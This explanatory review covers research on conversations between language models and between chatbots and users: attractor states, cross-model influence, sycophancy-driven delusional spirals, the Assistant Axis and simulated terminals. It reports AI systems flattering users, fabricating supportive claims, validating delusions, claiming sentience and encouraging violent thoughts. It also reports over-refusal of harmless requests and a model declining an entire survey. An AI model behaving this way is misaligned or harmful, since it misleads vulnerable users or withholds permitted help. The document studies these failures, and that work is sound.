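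### The same test on later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, repeats the test across several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 30-turn conversations with itself, each started with some variant of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table shows results for four of the models. The figures come from the card's text, except the emoji share for Haiku 4.5, which is an estimate from the card's chart in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web summary.

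| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself, 50% | single emoji, about 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | the performative side of the exchange, 46% | single emoji, 57% |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty, 50% | circular talk about being unable to end, 55% |

Here a bliss ending means long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Anthropic found none in any model from the 4.5 generation onward, but the endings that replaced them were usually no more substantial. Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of its conversations in exchanges of single emoji, even more often than Opus 4.6, and this was the most common ending across all the models. Emoji use did not follow a steady trend across successive models. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 only 0.2, and Mythos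 Preview 37.

The change of topic is partly due to how conversations are labeled. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But the uncertainty Mythos Preview discusses is mostly about its own experience. It typically opens by asking the other instance what its experience is like and requesting an answer that isn't rehearsed. Opus 4 opened with much the same question. The counting method also differs between the two cards. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* puts consciousness at about 35% for Opus 4 in the newer test, far below the 2025 figure of 90–100%, presumably because the newer figure covers only conversations where consciousness was the main topic.

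The endings changed in conversations between instances of Mythos Preview, which often remain coherent to the last turn but make no progress. In an example Anthropic published, the instances discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine, write a sonnet about it, and then try to say goodbye. One promises "No more echoes from me" and says it will let any further symbol be the last word. The other thanks it and declares its own message the last word, but the conversation continues with a turtle emoji.

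Anthropic observed that all the models lacked direction when they had no outside objective. Some pairs started by inventing a small task for themselves but lost track of it within a few turns.

### How far models pull each other

Self-play cannot show whether a model would behave differently with another partner. Ko and Geiping's debates, on 20 topics from the death penalty to Pokémon GO, include mixed pairs as well as pairs of copies. The researchers represented each reply by its *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that places it near similar texts, minus the average for its topic:

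$$x_i = e_i - \bar{e}_k$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of reply $i$ and $\bar{e}_k$ is the average for its topic $k$. The last reply of a debate is its endpoint. Let $s_A$ be model A's endpoint in self-play and $m_{A|B}$ its endpoint in a debate with model B on the same topic.

To test whether each model ends up in a region of its own, Ko and Geiping calculated a *basin separation*:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

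Here $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of A's self-play endpoints from their centre $\mu_A$, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Ko and Geiping take a value above 1 to mean that the nearest other model is farther away than A's own spread. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the score cannot fall below 1. The distance $d^2(A,B)$ always equals $W(A)$ plus the average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre, so

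$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{\min_{B \neq A} \operatorname{avg}_j \|s_{B,j} - \mu_A\|^2}{W(A)}$$

where $s_{B,j}$ are B's individual endpoints. Even two models with identically scattered endpoints would score 2. Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored less than that. By squared distance, Gemini Flash's endpoints were on average closer to the centre of each of these models than the model's own endpoints were.

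The repeated runs are better evidence that endings depend on the model. When Ko and Geiping reran some debates with different random seeds, the models returned to similar regions. The models also separated from one another when they were neutral discussants. But the regions are broad. Between the first turn and the last, replies on different topics moved closer together for three models and further apart for the other five. An attractor in mathematics draws neighbouring paths together, so the term fits those five only loosely.

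For mixed pairs, *pair contraction* compares the distance between the two models' endpoints with the distance between their endpoints in self-play:

$$C_{AB} = 1 - \frac{\|m_{A|B} - m_{B|A}\|}{\|s_A - s_B\|}$$

Contraction is 0% if two models end as far apart as they would have in self-play, where each talks to a copy of itself, and 100% if they end at the same point. The mean over 17 pairings was 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano contracted by 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart than in self-play, at −1.3%. Some of the contraction may not reflect any change of manner, because the two mixed-play endpoints are neighbouring messages in one conversation and so are likely to discuss the same detail of the topic, whereas the self-play endpoints come from separate conversations.

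Contraction doesn't show which model moved. For that, Ko and Geiping calculated the *partnerward pull*, the share of the way from A's self-play endpoint to B's that A covers when it debates B:

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}$$

A score of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and a score of 1 means it reached the partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665. GPT-4.1 nano was measured with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its average is weak evidence of how it would respond to others.

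The pull is also biased upward. Even if A ignored its partner completely, its endpoint would differ by chance from its self-play endpoint, and part of that difference would count as movement towards B because $s_A$ occurs in both brackets of the numerator. This should inflate the pull most for models whose endpoints vary a lot between runs. Haiku's endpoints vary about four times as much across topics as Gemini Flash's, yet its pull was lower than Gemini's 0.540, so its resistance is probably real. The bias makes it harder to say how much a typical model moves. Models also moved sideways by 73% to 89% of the distance between the two self-play endpoints, so a mixed debate is not simply a compromise between two styles.

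Ko and Geiping then had another model score the replies for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku's strongest trait was commenting on the conversation itself. It scored 0.331 out of 1, compared with 0.116 for the next model, and raised this trait in its partners more than any other model did. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 had the largest effect on how much their partners flattered. A habit can therefore pass between different models, which a study using only copies of one model could not have shown.

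Self-play did not consistently make the models' opinions more extreme. Ko and Geiping asked each model after every turn how far it agreed with statements about the topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. In self-play between neutral discussants, each model settled at its own level, with Grok supportive and Haiku a little below the midpoint. In mixed debates with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they argued, some GPT opposers came to support the proposal, and Grok stayed firmly in favour. These are self-reports, and 20 turns may be too few to show a slow drift. But if two copies of a model reliably radicalised each other, debates on the death penalty and animal testing would probably show it.

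### Does Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reach spiritual bliss?

Anthropic found no bliss endings in Claude models from the 4.5 generation on, including Sonnet 4.5, but Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, report that Sonnet 4.5 does reach the attractor. They ran self-play conversations of 60 messages with seven models, usually five conversations per model under the main prompt. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B entered the spiritual or symbolic phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

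Chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement about Sonnet 4.5. Five conversations is a small sample, but if the true rate of bliss endings were close to zero, even two or three in five would be very unlikely. The greater length of the conversations doesn't explain it either, because Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss within the first 30 messages. The remaining explanations are differences in the prompt, the judge and the definition of bliss.

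The prompt was more suggestive than Anthropic's. It told each instance that it was an AI agent in dialogue with another, free to explore any direction "that calls to you", and asked it to engage "authentically and thoughtfully". Anthropic's newer test told the model little more than that it may act freely. The longer prompt may well encourage talk about inner life, but it cannot be sufficient, because Haiku 4.5, Grok and GPT-4.1 nano received it too. It doesn't determine the outcome for susceptible models either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept the prompt for DeepSeek but replaced the opening "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. All five conversations that began with "Hello!" reached the attractor, but none of the three that began with arithmetic did.

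Sonnet 4.5 judged each complete transcript, including its own. Self-judgement is probably not the main problem, because Haiku 4.5 separately classified short stretches of each conversation and also placed Sonnet 4.5 in the last phases. But both judges had the same instructions, which named the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor" and required them to choose among six phases, each a step towards it. They had no category for an ordinary goodbye or for a loop about something else. Grok's example conversation had nothing spiritual in it, even at the end, but was classified as phase 1, "initialization".

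The definition of bliss makes the largest difference. Lopez-Sola and colleagues count both phase 5 and phase 6 as bliss. Phase 5 is spiritual or meditative language, and phase 6 is "symbolic compression", meaning emoji, blank space and very little prose. Anthropic treats exchanges of single emoji and of blank space as endings separate from bliss, so a conversation that dwindles to one emoji per turn could count as bliss in one study and not in the other.

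To guard against this, Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept a phase 6 label only if the conversation had spent at least four consecutive stretches in phase 4 or higher before its final block of identical messages. But phase 4 is gratitude, so a long, thankful farewell that fades into symbols can keep the label without any spiritual content.

The study labels its printed example from Sonnet 4.5 as phase 6. Near the end, the instances exchange short lines in italics about "peaceful silence and deep recognition". The excerpt has no capitals, infinity symbols or celebratory emoji. It resembles the later phases of Opus 4, but it doesn't match Anthropic's description of a bliss ending. The study also limited each reply from Sonnet 4.5 to 400 tokens (short pieces of text), which left less room for the long runs of symbols that Anthropic counted.

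The disagreement probably comes mostly from merging the two phases and from Anthropic's narrower definition, and partly from the prompt. Applying both sets of categories to the same transcripts would test this. Current evidence suggests that Sonnet 4.5 has lost the more flamboyant ending of the older Claude models but still tends to drift into solemn farewells.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also show that the drift occurs in models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes it hard to attribute to Anthropic's decisions about Claude's character.

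### What a finished conversation changes

To test whether a closed loop affects more than the language a model uses in the conversation, Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed each finished conversation in the model's context and then asked it unrelated questions. Some questions came from a psychological questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Without a conversation in context, the models generally rated the world lower than people do. With one, their scores rose on all four scales and moved closer to the human range. On a separate survey, the models became less inclined to explain things by mechanical causes and more inclined to say that morality is relative and that nature is conscious.

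After a conversation, every model with room to improve responded safely to a larger share of harmful requests, although GPT-4.1 nano's gain was marginal. The gains did not generally come from refusing everything, but Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. Gains were larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but this may reflect differences between the models, since those conversations came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek and the others mostly from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano. DeepSeek also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic, which suggests that spiritual content isn't necessary.

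Haiku 4.5 was the clearest example of a conversation affecting a later task. It answered all 42 questions of the worldview survey when its context was empty of conversation, and declined all 42 when its context included a conversation with another instance. In one refusal it wrote, "I won't return to performing certainty about things I'm uncertain about". Its partner had given it no new facts about politics or ethics, but the two had persuaded each other to adopt a standard of caution, which Haiku then applied to the survey.

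### Why conversations settle where they do

Four explanations have some support. They predict different outcomes when a model that reaches bliss talks to one that doesn't, so mixed pairs are a useful test.

One explanation is mutual amplification, which the writer Scott Alexander proposed. In the loop-gain model, a bias builds up only if both partners pass it on, so a partner that ignores compliments should weaken the effect in both. Ko and Geiping's results on flattery fit this account, since some models raise the level of flattery in others. In their results on opinions, each model settled at its own leaning, which shows that a bias does not have to keep growing. The account can fit both results by assuming a high gain for compliments and a low gain for opinions. To turn it into a real prediction, someone would have to measure those gains on single replies first and then forecast where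 the conversation ends.

A model can also escalate when its partner doesn't. Anthropic had a user send Mythos Preview nothing but the word "hi", over and over. After about seven puzzled replies, the model typically found a way to entertain itself, such as an animal story with a growing cast. It escalated this for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number, and eventually shrank its replies to an emoji or two or a "hi". The self-play conversations followed much the same course, building up and then collapsing into symbols, but here the partner sent nothing that could amplify the model's messages, so the model was apparently building on its own earlier ones.

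The blogger nostalgebraist argues that the cause is the assistant character that developers train models to play. In *The void* (2025), as Ko and Geiping summarise it, that character is never coherently defined, and the model fills it in with patterns from its training data. Ko and Geiping take this to mean that a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner training reinforced most. If so, changing the later stages of training should change the attractor, and the differences between successive Claude models suggest that it does. The explanation also fits a conversation between instances of GPT-4.1 nano, which behaved as assistants might without a user. They wrote a creation myth together and ended up offering each other help with formatting it as a PDF.

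This account predicts that in a mixed pair, a model with a well-defined character will keep its manner and a vaguely defined one will adopt its partner's. Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano, respectively, look like examples, but nobody has an independent measure of how well defined their characters are. Calling Haiku's character well defined because it resists its partners would be circular.

Agreeableness is a simpler explanation. If both instances are sycophantic, neither changes the subject or says that the conversation has become silly. One disagreeable partner should then be enough to prevent convergence. Grok 4.1 had the lowest agreement score in Ko and Geiping's debates, and its endpoints came at most 11.7% closer to any partner's. Nemotron, which scored high on agreement, had a partnerward pull of 0.588, second only to GPT-4.1 nano. However, agreeableness cannot explain where conversations go.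 Two agreeable models could spend 30 turns agreeing about cooking, but Opus 4 almost never did anything like that.

The last explanation is that a model is likely to repeat a phrase that has already occurred several times in its context. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), which Ko and Geiping discuss, examined this with a single model. In that study, led by a different Wang from the one behind the Moltbook study, the model paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on. The wording settled into a cycle of two, in which the model turned version A into version B and version B back into version A.

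A cycle of two makes sense for paraphrasing, because if B is a good rewording of A, then A is a good rewording of B. Once the model strongly prefers each as a rewording of the other, nothing in the task leads it to a third wording. Wang and his co-authors attribute the cycles to the self-reinforcing nature of next-token prediction, or writing text one token at a time. The task matters too. Ko and Geiping cite a follow-up by Tacheny (2026) that used instructions to negate a text and found that the prompt's wording strongly influenced whether the outputs converged or kept varying.

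Repetition can explain loops of any content. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' examples, two instances of Gemini ended by exchanging the word "Presence" in brackets. Two instances of Grok 4.3 followed an invented lawsuit about flooding, and message after message began with "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch", followed by the next hearing or appeal. The Grok conversation contains no gratitude or spirituality, but it is as stuck as the others. If this explanation is right, mixed pairs should take longer to start repeating, because each model adds wording unfamiliar to the other, but both should continue a pattern once it fills the context. Ko and Geiping did not measure repetition, and their mixed pairs had a topic and opposing roles, so their debates don't test this prediction.

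These explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of a conversation. Character and small biases could determine whether two models turn to consciousness or to lawsuits, agreeableness could explain why neither objects, and repetition could explain why the last turns look so alike. Having to reply adds to all of these effects, as Opus 4 stopped after seven turns when it was able to. None of these experiments let a model that reaches bliss talk freely with one that doesn't. If the first model kept up its spiritual talk without the other joining in, that would favour the explanation from character. If its spiritual talk faded, amplification or agreeableness would look more likely.

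Another way to test these explanations is to look at what happens when a model breaks the pattern itself. In the printed conversation between two instances of Sonnet 4.5, the closing formulas shrink until one instance declares the exchange "Complete". Then an instance drops the formulas, writes in ordinary sentences that the conversation was an extraordinary journey, and thanks its partner for it. If repetition alone were driving the conversation, another formula should have been the most likely continuation. Steady amplification would have produced something more exalted. A return to the habits of a polite assistant summing up fits the explanation from character better, although one excerpt is weak evidence. The message is still full of praise, so the agreeableness continues after the pattern breaks.

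A model may also write that the loop should stop. In an informal test with repeated "hi" messages, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned the user that it would stop responding if they continued, and from then on it replied only "[No response]". Mythos Preview explicitly identifies its loops but fails to leave them, because the other instance continues the exchange by replying that it agrees they should stop.

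## What a person in the conversation changes

Adding a person to the conversation doesn't always stop a loop. In the repeated "hi" test, a user takes every other turn, and Claude Mythos Preview still spends dozens of turns elaborating on its own messages. The effect also differs depending on whether the person brings agreement or facts and objections.

### A person who brings nothing

A "hi" comes from outside the exchange but contains nothing the model could check a claim against. Each "hi" differs from the last only in its number in the sequence, and Mythos Preview drew heavily on that number. In one of the stories Anthropic summarises, the model set itself milestones, with a haiku at 15, a screenplay at 20 and "Transcendence" at 50. Another story had a shelf of prime numbers with names such as Gerald and Maureen. In a third, eleven animals from the land of Hi-topia went on a quest against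 Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter.

Mythos Preview sometimes invited the next "hi" and sometimes tried to get the user to write something else. In informal one-off tests of earlier Claude models, Opus 3 treated the exchange as a meditative ritual, Opus 4 supplied a fun fact for each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Anthropic studied Mythos Preview on a larger scale but doesn't report the number of conversations or whether an informative message halfway through would have ended the story.

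### A person who agrees

A person who agrees with a chatbot adds conviction but no evidence. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could become a loop. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which shapes the chatbot's next reply. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

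To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations about a worker whose team had gone to lunch without them. One instance of GPT-4o-mini played the worker, with varying degrees of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third instance rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Each extra point in the chatbot's message predicted 0.37 points more in the worker's next message, and each extra point in the worker's message predicted 0.45 points more in the chatbot's next message. But no person took part, so this is self-play with one instance in a human role. Some chatbots were also told to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation can't show how often such a loop would start by itself.

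### Would a perfectly rational user be safe?

One might blame these loops on careless thinking. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a simulated user who applies Bayes' rule without error. The user starts undecided about a claim that is in fact false. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to their current belief.
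2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$ the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief as if the chatbot were always impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With an always sycophantic one it happened half the time, because the user received no information about the truth and their first stated opinion was equally likely to be true or false. Even a sycophancy level of $\pi = 0.1$ raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up reports at random did less damage than one that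 made them up to please the user.

Forcing the chatbot to be truthful helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which fact to mention. The model's assumptions show why. A user who is almost certain of the falsehood states it nearly every round. At least one of the two facts will favour it 64% of the time, so a truthful sycophant reports something on the side of the truth only 36% of the time. The user's belief then tends to move further from the truth if fewer than half of all reports favour the truth:

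$$\text{made-up reports:}\quad 0.6\,(1-\pi) < 0.5 \;\text{ when }\; \pi > 0.17$$

$$\text{true reports only:}\quad 0.6\,(1-\pi) + 0.36\,\pi < 0.5 \;\text{ when }\; \pi > 0.42$$

Above these levels, a false belief sustains itself once the user holds it firmly. Below them, a run of bad luck can still mislead the user, who then tends to recover.

Chandra and colleagues then told the user the chatbot's whole strategy except the value of $\pi$, which the user had to estimate during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They declined from 0.6 upwards because such constant flattery is easy to detect. Selected truths caused more spirals in this informed user than fabrications did, probably because they are harder to detect.

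The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" makes the danger to the informed user sound greater than it is. When a user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, the odds they give a falsehood form a martingale, a process that discussion among agents also resembled. Odds that start at 1 and can't fall below 0 have at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99. The informed user therefore becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to a user who wrongly trusts the chatbot, however well they reason. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

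### Evidence from real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. In the researchers' statistical model, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades over time. The table gives the average strength of the influence as an increase in the log-odds that a message endorses a delusion. It also gives the influence's half-life, counted in turns by the influenced speaker.

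| Influence | Average strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A strength of 1.09 roughly triples the odds. The user's influence on the chatbot was very strong at first but faded fastest. The statistical model fitted the messages much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which suggests a two-way loop rather than a chatbot that only echoes its user. The largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, which also seemed to drive the "hi" conversations.

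These are patterns in time and don't prove causation. A long conversation about a mystical theory could make every message in it more likely to endorse a delusion, and that shared theme might then appear as influence in the statistical model. The labels are also rough. About a third of the user messages that the language model flagged as delusional were not delusional according to the majority of three human raters.

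*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages to 19 such users, many of them from the same support group. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of messages, and when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers selected these users because something had gone badly wrong, so the figures describe harmful conversations and are weak evidence about typical ones.

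Clinical evidence is much thinner. Moore and colleagues cite one published case study and a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Dohnány and colleagues, some of whom treat patients, report similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania, but call many aspects of their proposal speculative. According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), many of the people in reported cases already had mental health conditions. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with folie à deux because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and notes that nobody has systematically established what most of these people are suffering from. Chatbots may therefore have caused some of the delusions, worsened others, and in some cases only supplied the subject matter.

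### What human raters leave behind

Sycophancy comes partly from people who rate a model's answers during training and never see the conversation in which it appears. Chandra and colleagues attribute it to RLHF because people often give good ratings to answers they find agreeable, and they cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma and others (2023). Dohnány and colleagues add that people prefer information that supports what they already believe and reasoning that leads to comforting conclusions.

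A weak preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 60% of the time, or with odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard reward model turns this into a difference in score of $\Delta r = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. In a common form of RLHF, developers train for a high score but penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. If $c$ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of the training is

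$$\text{odds of agreeing after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta r / c}$$

With $c = 0.5$, a model that used to agree half the time will agree 69% of the time. With $c = 0.1$, it will agree 98% of the time, although the raters' preference hasn't changed. This example uses invented numbers, and real training doesn't reach the ideal result, but it illustrates why a model can be much more agreeable than the people who rated it.

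Fanous and others measured sycophancy rates of 50–70% across several leading models in 2025, which Chandra and colleagues use as an order-of-magnitude estimate of how common sycophancy is in practice. If that rate applied directly to their simulation, a firmly held false belief would sustain itself even with a chatbot that told only the truth.

When two models trained to please human raters talk to each other, the raters' preferences still influence the conversation because they remain in both models' weights. The models go on pleasing each other, with no person present who might object.

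### The Assistant Axis

Post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, also gives a model its usual character, that of a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how far a model has moved from it. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the models' *activations*, the internal numbers computed for each token, and subtracted one average from the other:

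$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{characters}}$$

This difference is the *Assistant Axis*, a direction in activation space. A reply's position along it shows how closely the model keeps to its assistant character.

Changing the activations artificially confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and a strong push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. The spiritual talk between Claude instances resembles this prose and might come from a similar departure from the assistant character, but that is a guess, because Lu and colleagues studied neither Claude nor self-play.

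The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, and drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept them near that end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away. Here too, other language models played the users, so the results are about pairs of models, one of which imitates a person.

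To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which changes the activations $h$ at several layers of the model whenever their position along the axis falls below a minimum $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along the axis. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of $v$ when the position is 3 and changes nothing when the position is above 5. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a malicious character, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

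Capping also helped in a simulated conversation with a delusional user, who had come to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind. Uncapped Qwen called the user a pioneer, while capped Qwen hedged and gently encouraged healthier behaviour. However, the researchers replayed the original user's messages word for word, so the user could not react to the new answers. The capped model had no new facts about the user's theory and was only less willing to go along with it, which suggests that resistance can help even without new information.

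### A person who objects or brings facts

A user's objections can push a conversation in the wrong direction, because a model that gives way to any objection will adopt the user's mistakes as easily as their corrections. In the same simulated delusion, Qwen began with cautious answers about its own awareness, but the user kept rejecting them as hedging until the caution disappeared. Dohnány and colleagues also note that chatbots abandon correct positions too readily when a user challenges them.

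Facts from outside the conversation can also fail to end the loop. The user mentioned that family members were worried, which might have ended it. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and treated the family as people who couldn't see what the user saw.

Ordinary requests sometimes worked better. In another test, the user first told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information. Practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually moved it back towards the assistant end of the axis. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

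Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, which would help anyone trying to correct a model, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The content of a message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved. The first figure may partly reflect the subject of the conversation, since messages about code resemble one another and conversations about code stay near the assistant end throughout. The long self-influence in Mehta and colleagues' chat logs also suggests that one good message may not be enough to correct a model.

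Chandra and colleagues' simulated user hears only from the chatbot. If the user also received one fact per round from an impartial source, the chatbot would have to be twice as sycophantic for a firm false belief to sustain itself. The threshold level of sycophancy would rise from 17% to 33% for a chatbot that makes things up and from 42% to 83% for one that tells only selected truths. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that authentic outside evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback.

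No study here compares a person who corrects the model, one who agrees with it and one who adds no information, in otherwise identical conversations with the same model. Mehta and colleagues did not examine what happened when a chatbot refused or corrected a delusion, and they consider it unethical to provoke one in an experiment. The existing evidence does count against the idea that a person's absence causes the loop. Whether a person helps depends on how much independent information they bring and how firmly they resist what the model has already written.

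## The command line as a substitute for physical reality

People can talk one another into many false beliefs, but the physical world limits how far some of those beliefs can go. A person who expects one more stair than there is finds out as soon as their foot comes down. Software agents rarely deal with the physical world directly, but many of them have a *command line*, a text window in which a user types an instruction and the computer prints the result. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder and `cat` prints a file's contents. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) calls agents that work this way "the closest thing language models have to an embodied setting". If that is right, a command line might correct an agent when no person is there to do it.

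Whether it can depends on four properties:

1. The replies are *independent* of what the agent expects or hopes for.
2. Effects *persist*. A deleted file is still gone ten commands later, even if the agent has forgotten deleting it.
3. Actions can *fail*, however reasonable they seemed to the agent.
4. The replies *cover* the question at issue.

The staircase has all four properties for a belief about the number of stairs, while another language model in a chat usually has only coverage. The other model can discuss anything, but it tends to follow the agent's lead and seldom objects, and whatever the two establish lasts only as long as their context.

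A *real terminal* is a command line whose replies come from an operating system that executes the commands. In a *simulated terminal*, a language model writes the replies, though the two can look identical on screen.

### The Infinite Backrooms

On 19 March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a technologist from New Zealand, opened a website that became known as the Infinite Backrooms. It published conversations between two instances of Claude 3 Opus. Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* reproduces his explanation that if one Claude pretends to be a command line and another uses it, "things get very weird very fast". One instance played the terminal, using a prompt that another user had posted on X four days before the site opened. The other instance, here called the explorer, could type any command.

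The invitation to the explorer mentioned another Claude that had found the experience "quite expansive and illuminating", and promised that a person would guide the conversation and provide "stability and grounding if needed". According to *truth terminal a reconstruction of events*, Ayrey never intervened. That account also says he trained Claude further for the project, but a correction on the same page says he only prompted it.

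In an article about Ayrey for the online publication Pirate Wires, Dodge (2025) reports that the collection contains 9,000 conversations, some of which Ayrey later used to train another model, Truth Terminal. Ayrey estimates that the instances converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism in about a third of the conversations. The site was public more than a year before Anthropic described spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4. However, the conversations are weak evidence of what Claude does unprompted, because the invitation had already proposed exploring "the boundaries of your cognition".

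The code of a public replication shows that the loop is closed because no operating system is involved. After each turn, the program adds the new message to both models' contexts, labelled as the model's own words in one and as the user's words in the other. The prompt for the terminal includes the phrase "hyperstition is necessary" (hyperstition is a term for fictions that become real because people believe in them). In one log, a GPT-4o explorer listed the files on the imaginary computer and opened readme.txt, which welcomed it to "the hyperstition simulator". The word "hyperstition" came from the terminal's instructions, but the explorer encountered it as text in a file.

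The same explorer then entered a command to run a script, and the model playing the terminal responded with a claim that perception and reality were entwined in an infinite feedback loop. No script had run, and none of the explorer's commands in that log failed. Near the end, the explorer entered commands to save a sentence to a file and print the file, and the sentence appeared. It had typed both commands in one message, so the model playing the terminal only had to copy the sentence to make the file appear to persist.

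A simulated terminal can also print error messages. In an exchange between two instances of Claude 3 Opus, the command "status" returned a report that the "Reality Matrix" was degraded, and an error about "Semiotic Instability" followed soon after. These errors were part of the story and didn't prevent the explorer from doing anything. In both published logs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the conversation ended after one or two messages because the explorer declined to take part.

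In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey calls language models "world simulators" and describes the helpful assistant as just one of the things they simulate. This is a fair description of why the set-up works, since a model that has read many records of terminal sessions can write a plausible new one. But the most plausible reply to a command usually fits the command's assumptions, and an agent with a false belief needs a reply that contradicts that belief.

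Another version in the replication uses an ordinary program to answer the commands. Its prompt tells the explorer to put all comments into notes because the program will otherwise return an error. This is a modest obstacle, but the explorer can't persuade the program to remove it.

### Opening a file that does not exist

Suppose the AI Village's agents believe that the file contacts.csv holds their 93 addresses, and one of them types `cat contacts.csv`. If the file doesn't exist, a real terminal prints "No such file or directory". A simulated terminal will probably print a table of names and email addresses, because that is what usually follows such a command, and the agent may start emailing them.

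How much the agent should learn from seeing a table depends on how many times more likely contents are to appear if the file exists than if it doesn't.

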